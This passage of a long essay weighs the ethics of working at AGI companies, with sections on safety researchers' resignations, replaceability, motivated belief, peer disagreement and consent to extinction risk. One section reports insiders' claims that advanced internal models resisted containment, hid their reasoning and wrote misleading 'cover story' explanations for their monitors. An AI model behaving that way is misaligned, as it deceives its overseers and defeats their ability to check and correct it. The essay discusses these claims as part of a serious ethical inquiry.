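Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew Hubinger's reply, had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Karnofsky attributes the same race to other people and asks how best to act given that it exists, while Coxon blames both of his former employers for it. Coxon also asked their remaining staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One researcher's departure barely slows a company, but a resignation that persuaded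 fifty others to leave might, so how a person leaves can matter more than the loss of their labour.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn after three and a half years. He wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), and presumably he would accept the work if they did. He objects to habits that make disaster more likely, and a company could change those without giving up on AGI.

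### Staff who think the models are too dangerous to release

Many of the people who share these fears have stayed. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

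Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models altogether. People with the same values and the same estimate of today's risk can still disagree about this if they expect safety research to progress at different rates. Suppose two employees share Ana's values, so they would accept a risk of extinction of up to 33%. Both put the risk from releasing a model today at 40%, so neither would release it. One expects a year of safety work to halve the risk to 20%, which would make a later release acceptable. The other thinks no known method will reduce the risk, and sees no point in building a still more capable model that nobody can safely use.

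A third option under discussion is to keep future models inside the companies. This would protect against misuse by outsiders, but Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. And if only a company's own staff have access to far more capable systems, one of the main conditions for an AI-enabled coup is met. An employee who chose this option out of fear of extinction might reduce that risk only slightly while increasing the risk of concentrated control.

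Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. It had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson addressed the demand to stop training. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

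People who talk to a reporter about their fears are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the report gives no number, only "many". Still, it is some evidence against Karnofsky's 2025 forecast. He said then that he would look foolish if the people racing wanted to slow down. By late 2026 Altman was praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Karnofsky could reply that the people he named as unlikely to feel this way were Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China. But restraint by some leaders makes it easier to believe that one company's decision to stop could influence another's.

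### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in December 1944. People often describe him as the only scientist who left it on grounds of conscience. He gave his reasons forty years later in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought that only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop Hitler from using it. He never wanted the Allies to drop one. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its project, he had no reason to stay, and he asked to go home.

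Rotblat's argument has the same form as Karnofsky's. Rotblat would not have built the bomb if nobody else could, but he was willing to when a rival might. Once the rival was gone, the alternative to building the bomb was again a world without it, so the same values led him to leave.

Rotblat's reason depended on one fact that could turn out to be false, whereas the AI companies have many rivals, and if one drops out, another can take its place in the argument. For OpenAI's founders the rival was Google, and now it is usually China. This may accurately describe a crowded field, but it also means that someone who joins because of rivals may never see an event that would prompt them to leave, unless they decide in advance what it would be. Karnofsky has partly done so. He said he would want no part of a company that had an AI capable of unlimited harm and concrete signs that the AI meant to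 do harm. If the signs were ambiguous, he would want to know whether a pause would lead others to stop.

Rotblat later asked why the other scientists had stayed. The most common reason, he wrote, was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others had a new justification, that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

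Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. The authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he had no chance to persuade them. Leaving achieved almost nothing by the formula for one person's contribution. Rotblat seems to have thought that working on such a weapon needed a justification, and that without one he should go, whether or not leaving made a difference.

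| Person | Decision | What mainly decides it | What would probably change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Joined Anthropic | His own contribution | More useful work elsewhere |
| Karnofsky | Joined Anthropic | Rivals who won't stop | Evidence that a pause would spread |
| Amodei | Went into AI | The value of faster medicine | Danger that outweighs the cures |
| Hinton | Left Google | A shorter forecast, and freedom to speak | Strong evidence that AI is far off or safe |
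| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | Lost trust in its leaders | More responsible conduct as AGI approached |
| Kalinowski | Left OpenAI | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Guardrails agreed before the deal |
| Soares | Refuses to build | Near-certain extinction | A far more reliable way to set an AI's goals |
| Rotblat | Left the Manhattan Project | The end of the German project | A German bomb |

The last column is inferred from what each person said. Only Kalinowski's decision depended mainly on limits she would not compromise on, while Amodei's was the only one that depended mainly on how good success would be. Most of the others could in principle have decided differently if the facts had changed, even with the same values.

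### What one more employee changes

In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours separates two kinds of job at leading AI companies. Some roles aim directly at reducing risk, such as research on alignment or protecting a model's weights from theft. 80,000 Hours thinks these can be worthwhile even at a company that is making the world more dangerous. Most other roles, including sales, fundraising and research on more capable models, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It advises people to avoid those roles unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal.

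The common defence of the second kind of job, that somebody else would do it anyway, is weak according to the guide. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high pay and rapid hiring suggest that these companies can't find all the people they want. If there is a 30% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and a replacement would be 90% as productive, then taking the job adds 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% of the work the person does there. Replaceability therefore reduces their effect by almost two-thirds.

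The likelihood that someone else would take a harmful job can't make it a good one. If a likely replacement reduces a person's effect on every risk in the same proportion, the harm is smaller but still a harm. The same reduction applies to good work, so a safety researcher can't claim full credit for a discovery that a colleague would have made next year. Replaceability matters more when the replacement would behave differently. Someone willing to halt an unsafe launch may do a great deal of good in a post where the next candidate would have allowed it.

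Another defence is that one person makes little difference. The guide quotes an anonymous adviser who argued that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser thought that what this person learned could do much more for safety later. But if research on more capable AI raises the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points in total, and 6,000 people contribute equally, each adds a 1 in 60,000 chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 133,000 lives. The 10 points are invented, but even a small share of a risk to everyone is a lot for one person to be responsible for.

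Even safety work can speed up AI development, because companies sell more of a model that does what its users want. The guide's example is training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique and which has arguably sped up the whole field. Hiring safety researchers can have a similar effect. Karnofsky has observed that when a company's safety researchers leave, it replaces them with people from capabilities work. If so, a new safety researcher may free someone else to go back to making models more powerful.

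Some people think extra speed now could be harmless or even helpful. If AI research slowed while the supply of chips kept growing, a later breakthrough could use all that computing power at once and leave less time to adapt. OpenAI has made a version of this argument. The guide notes that Altman's large investments in computing power undercut it in OpenAI's case, since they add to the supply that would make a later jump dangerous.

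Influence from inside is harder to assess. The guide says that staff can act as a company's conscience, but that this often makes no difference and shouldn't be a main reason for joining. A more recent appeal, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, is more hopeful, telling people at these companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". It credits current OpenAI employees with getting clarifications and commitments from the company about its political activities. This is evidence that staff can change a company's conduct on a particular issue, but much weaker evidence that they could make it give up a lead over its competitors.

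Karnofsky suggests that of every ten talented people who care about safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find, so that being careful helps companies hire. The others could go where colleagues like them are scarce. This advice strengthens Anthropic, his own employer, if one accepts his opinion of the company. But Carlsmith acknowledged when he joined Anthropic that if too many safety researchers gather in one company, they may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it.

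### Whether the job changes the person

Someone who joins an AGI company with sensible doubts may lose them for bad reasons, such as money. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, about $29 billion each. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with billions. Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which came up at the 2026 trial, is similar in size. Ordinary employees have far less money at stake, but 80,000 Hours warns that high pay and shares that vest over several years can keep people in a job after they have decided they should leave.

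An executive with a billion dollars of shares in an AI company may find reasons to think the risk of extinction is low, because the shares' value depends on the company continuing development. An executive with the same amount in government bonds would have good reason to want a pause if the risk were high. Wealth by itself needn't make people more reckless about extinction, and in Jones's model the rich should accept less risk than the poor.

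Experiments suggest that people bend their beliefs in this way. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people read the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident, guessed what the judge had awarded, and then bargained as plaintiff and defendant. When they knew their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Having a stake in the answer apparently affected how they read the evidence.

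This suggests that people should work out what they think before they join. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk while he was still at Open Philanthropy, and he counts himself lucky that he had. He has since accepted Anthropic shares, partly for the good he could do by giving money away and partly for his own freedom and family. He says he may give them up if they seem to be distorting his judgement. Another Anthropic employee, replying to criticism of that choice, said he had never noticed the value of his shares influencing him when he argued for costly safety measures. As a reader pointed out, people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The participants in the lawsuit experiment probably didn't notice that they were being influenced either.

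Speaking for a company may itself shift employees' beliefs in its favour. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign experienced debaters a side at random. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and neither an hour of hearing the opposing case nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy undid the shift. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they might be larger for employees, who may argue for their company for years rather than an afternoon, among friends who are doing the same.

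Neither experiment concerned careers or extinction, and both measured beliefs about facts more directly than values. This matters because people can change their minds about AGI without caring less about human survival. When there is no risk of concentrated control, Ben accepts up to a 9% chance of extinction. If two years in a friendly office lowered his estimate of that chance from 12% to 8%, he would go from opposing the project to supporting it without any change in his values.

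A company can seem to grow less worried about AGI without anyone changing their mind, because the most worried employees leave. Suppose ten employees put the risk of extinction at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. Their average is 11%. If the five most worried leave, the average falls to 6%. Groups of worried employees have left OpenAI at least twice. Seven people left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic in 2021, and several senior safety researchers resigned in the spring of 2024. 80,000 Hours tells job applicants that the employees they meet are mostly honest, but warns that companies select people who believe in their decisions.

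Pay and company loyalty don't reliably silence doubt, since Axios found many people at two of the richest AI companies who thought their own models too dangerous to release. Pay may be more effective at keeping worried people in their jobs. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, didn't say exactly why he resigned in February 2026. But in his letter to colleagues, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

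People outside the companies face such pressures too. Someone whose friends and readers all expect catastrophe would find it hard to announce that the risk had fallen. Asked about his family's stake in Anthropic, Karnofsky said that he had never cared much about money but that nobody should take his word for it. He said listeners should judge his arguments and allow for his incentives. This is reasonable advice, but it is hard to follow when much of the evidence about the models is secret. No published study appears to have asked AI researchers about the risk before they were hired and again a few years later. Until one does, outsiders can compare earlier and later views only for the few who, like Carlsmith, wrote theirs down before joining.

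## Reasonable disagreement and risks imposed on others

If there is no danger of concentrated control, Ana accepts up to a 33% risk of extinction and Ben accepts up to 9%, although they agree on every forecast. One of them may be wrong about what success is worth, or both may be reasonable. But even if Ana's values are reasonable, she may not have the right to act on them, because Ben and eight billion other people would share the danger.

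### How much of the disagreement is about facts

Ana and Ben decide differently only when the risk is between 9% and 33%. At 5% both would go ahead, and at 50% both would refuse.

Many experts' forecasts fall outside that range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents to the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that Roman Yampolskiy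 puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Someone with a forecast like either of these would make the same decision with Ana's values as with Ben's.

Later evidence can settle some of these disputes. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

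The same panel of experts answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. So two experts can disagree about the risk mainly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules in time.

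Other evidence may come too late, so people can still disagree about a factual question when they have to decide. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% and warns that nobody will have the answers in time.

We learn much less about values from these surveys. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 4% named the concentration of power. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the focus on extinction. But a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The final sample also includes only about 4% of the people invited.

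Their comparison with the British public, based on a 2023 government survey, is more useful. The harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more about benefits. 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. They may disagree about G, or about what AI will be able to do. To tell which, someone would have to give people fixed probabilities and ask whether they would go ahead.

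### Why reasonable people value things differently

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls lists the "burdens of judgment", reasons why careful and sincere people reach different conclusions. The evidence is complicated, and people who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Concepts such as freedom and control are vague in borderline cases. People's experience also affects what they care about. Because of his father's death, Amodei may value faster medicine more than a refugee from a dictatorship does, and neither need be mistaken.

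Some valuations are still unreasonable. Ana's valuation would be unreasonable if it gave no weight to other people's deaths, or if it depended on a belief she had no grounds for, such as that everyone will get the new medicines. She should also be suspicious of her valuation if it went up when she received shares in an AI company.

Rawls concluded that reasonable people who recognise these burdens won't use state power to impose their whole philosophy of life on others. His argument is about states, so it doesn't apply directly to AI companies. But nobody could escape a failed superintelligence by moving to another country, as people can escape a bad law.

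The philosopher Ruth Chang offers another reason why two people might differ without either being wrong. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose someone has to choose between an ordinary lifespan in a free country and a thousand years under a ruler who shares the wealth, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, adding one year to the life under the ruler would make it the better option. Most people would still be torn, so the options can't have been equal.

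Joseph Raz instead thinks the options in such cases are incomparable, while John Broome thinks "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang replies to Raz that a free life is clearly better than a thousand years under a torturer, and that if the torturer became kinder in tiny steps, it is implausible that any one step could make the two lives impossible to compare. Broome's view explains the same gradual change without a new relation, so her argument is stronger against Raz than against Broome.

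If Chang is right, D may be a range instead of a number. Suppose Ana can say only that it lies between 5 and 20. If extinction is impossible, her limit on concentrated control, G/(G + D), is between 33% and 67%. She should go ahead if the risk is below 33% and refuse if it is above 67%, but in between, her values don't favour either choice. Chang thinks people in this position can create a reason to choose one option by committing to it. Two people could then commit to opposite options without either being mistaken. But Ana's commitment gives a reason only to Ana, so she can't use it to explain to Ben why he should run the risk.

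### Whether to move towards someone who disagrees

Ben might wonder why he should trust his own judgement when Ana is just as clever and well informed. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a similar "equal weight" view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that how far you should defer to someone depends on how reliable you thought they were before you disagreed, so you can't decide that your friend is bad at arithmetic just because she got a different answer.

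In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. If Ben read it correctly and Ana misread it, his conclusion has better support than hers, and splitting the difference would give her mistake as much weight as his correct reading. Defenders of Christensen's view can reply that Ben doesn't know who misread it, since Ana feels just as sure. Kelly is right that good reasoning still matters, but that helps Ben little in practice unless he can find Ana's error.

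People who agree on the facts about AGI may still disagree about whether to build it. Suppose Ana puts the risk of extinction at 4% and Ben puts it at 20%, and they then agree on 12%. Ana would still go ahead and Ben would still refuse, because 12% is below the highest risk she would accept and above the highest he would accept.

They could also split the difference on G, which would give them both a value of 6 and a limit of 6/26, or 23%, so both would go ahead. But Elga thinks his rule rarely requires this in moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable about abortion. People's valuations of AGI similarly depend on their views about death, progress and freedom.

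The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he used to worry more about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. When Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute, Gowers agreed and decided it was time to think the risk through. Studying the question is a sensible response to disagreement for someone who isn't yet as well informed as the people who disagree with him. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so many of the experts who disagree aren't equally informed either. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to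 read about safety.

### If values are objective, and if they aren't

A realist about value thinks that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose Ana says success is half as good as extinction is bad, and Ben says it is a tenth as good. On the realist view, at most one of them is right, unless the outcomes are on a par. Each should treat the other's view as a sign that they may be wrong, just as they would in a disagreement about facts. A realist can still accept that the same event benefits people by different amounts. A dying patient has more to gain from a medical breakthrough than a healthy student, so the two can correctly give it different values for themselves.

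Subjectivists hold that an outcome's value to someone depends on what that person cares about, perhaps after learning the facts and thinking carefully. On this view, Ana and Ben can both be right about their own lives, and they have no more need to compromise than two people with different tastes in music.

Subjectivism makes Ana's values easier to defend but makes it harder for her to justify imposing the risk on others. If success is worth 10 to her only because of what she cares about, she can't claim that it is worth 10 to Ben. If she were a realist, she could argue that Ben underestimates how much he would benefit. But she would then be risking his life for his own good over his objection, which is the paternalism Häggström complains of. She would also have to be confident that she, rather than Ben, has the value right.

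### Roulette without permission

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life. Stuart Russell objects that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth "without our permission" (podcast interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*). Bostrom's reply that people will die anyway addresses the odds but not the lack of permission.

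Russell also blames governments. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies do this. He believes that the chief executives all want to stop but that investors would replace anyone who stopped alone. If he is right, only governments could give or refuse the permission the companies lack on the public's behalf.

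In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could override that right. Standard risk analysis accepts a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm, which is the basic inequality applied to a whole society. Hansson objects that this lets benefits to one person justify risks to another.

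Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths and releasing the gas would cause 10. He thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one person.

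Requiring everyone's consent doesn't work either. Driving and heating with coal both create small risks for other people, so anyone could forbid their neighbours from doing them, and society couldn't function. Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and everyone benefits from being able to travel.

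AGI is much less like driving, because a few companies can expose everyone else to superintelligence and nobody else can do the same to them. The benefits could also be very unequal if the companies' owners become enormously rich and poor countries have to wait for the medicines. Guaranteeing everyone a share of the gains would help. But if the risk of extinction is 10%, launching is worth 7 points to Ana and −0.2 to Ben, so by his own values the system still doesn't work to his advantage.

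### Expected burdens and actual burdens

Hansson's rule requires a justification that each person could accept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his theory of right and wrong, contractualism, on a similar idea. An act is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. On this view, small complaints can't be added together to outweigh a serious one, so sparing any number of people a headache never justifies letting one person die.

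Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. In Johann Frick's main example, as Rüger (2018) describes it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

Scanlon originally judged such choices by the burdens people would actually bear. With a million children, Vaccine 2 is almost certain to leave somebody dead, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this view Vaccine 1 is right. Frick looks at each child's prospects before the choice. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Whatever happens, one can tell each child that Vaccine 2 was in their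 best interest. Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

Rüger thinks he shouldn't have. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one dead or injure the other 25, reducing each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is the one who would die, contractualists say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the fatal box. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then 9.62 if the villain is allowed to kill that person and 9.52 if they are saved, so Frick's test favours the killing. It seems wrong for someone to lose their protection because nobody can see who they are.

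This objection matters less for extinction, because the risk falls on everyone together rather than on a hidden minority who will die so that the rest can benefit. A 10% risk of extinction also means a 90% chance that the launch kills nobody, so a test based on actual burdens gives no clear result in advance. The objection matters more for concentrated control, because a ruler might treat most people well and persecute one in a thousand. Nobody knows before the launch who the victims will be, so each person's expected burden is small and the launch could pass Frick's test, even though each victim would have an overwhelming complaint afterward.

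Both tests also need a way to measure complaints. If people could set the size of their own complaints, Ana would have a complaint of 7 points against a company that held back, while Ben would have a complaint of only 0.2 points against the launch. Whoever wanted AGI most would then decide for everyone. Scanlon avoids this by counting only reasons that people in a given situation generally have, such as a reason to avoid an early death. On his theory, Ana can't use her unusually high G to justify endangering Ben.

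### The deaths a ban would cause

People who die during a ban on AGI haven't agreed to the ban either. About 62 million people die each year. If AGI would immediately have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year ban would result in as many expected deaths among people now alive as a 0.8% chance of extinction, and a five-year ban would result in as many as a 4% chance. If AGI would have prevented only one death in ten, the five-year figure falls to 0.4%.

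A dying patient has the strongest complaint against a ban on launching AGI. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing her in time. A ban would take away her only chance of survival so that healthy people can avoid the 10% risk. Like Hansson's repairman, she would bear a heavy burden to spare others a much smaller one.

Most people, though, see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them. A hospital couldn't make this patient's medicine by a process with a 10% chance of blowing up the city, even if she would certainly die without it. A ban goes further than failing to save her, because it stops other people from trying. But governments often forbid endangering bystanders, even for a good purpose. Her death is a strong reason to end a ban as soon as that is safe, but it does little to justify launching without asking the people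 who would share the risk.

### What the public has agreed to

Polls are the closest available evidence of what the people exposed to these risks think about them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI among those two issues.

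These voters may be silent about extinction because they don't care, as the title of Jain's article suggests, or because they think it would happen long after their deaths or that voting can't prevent it. Ana has an unusually high tolerance for risk, but she would refuse to go ahead if she thought extinction likely. It would be strange to treat the voters' silence as consent to a risk that even she would reject.

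Many people hadn't heard about the risk, so they couldn't have consented to it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when millions discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe. The public also seems to expect less harm than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public said 35%, while the median among experts was 62%.

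In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes these figures. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so the poll's wording deserves some caution. Taken literally, "proven safe" means no risk at all, but some respondents may have meant only that superhuman AI should be as safe as a new medicine when it is launched.

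The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". By the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right.

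The two conditions roughly separate facts from values. Scientists could agree that superintelligence would be safe, and the public could still reject it because they didn't want to live in a world run by a few companies. The statement would then keep the ban in place. But it doesn't define strong support or specify which public has to give it. If 70% of Americans approved, they would be imposing the risk on the other 30% and on everyone abroad. Requiring unanimity would bring back Hansson's problem, since one person could block a launch that might save millions. A vote is still a better basis for imposing the risk than a founder's private valuation, because it gives the people exposed some say.

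### Compton's limit

None of these polls gives a figure for how much risk people would accept. The best-known figure for a danger to all of humanity comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as Nautilus recounts.

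The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. According to her article, he would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put them slightly lower. Under the basic inequality, a limit of three in a million implies that extinction would be about 333,000 times as bad as having the bomb would be good, whereas for Ana it is only twice as bad as success is good. Compton's figure is close to the limits commonly proposed for ordinary lethal risks, which Hansson puts between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

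It is doubtful whether Compton ever set such a limit. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million. In another version of the piece, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan that he had been completely certain the test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and had worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work.

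Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no number. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they couldn't explode the air or the sea. That standard is closer to the poll's "proven safe" than to a limit of three in a million, and it fits Bethe's account better. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have added the number years later to convey how sure he had been. Either way, a few scientists settled the question in secret, and the people whose lives depended on the answer learned of it only after the war.
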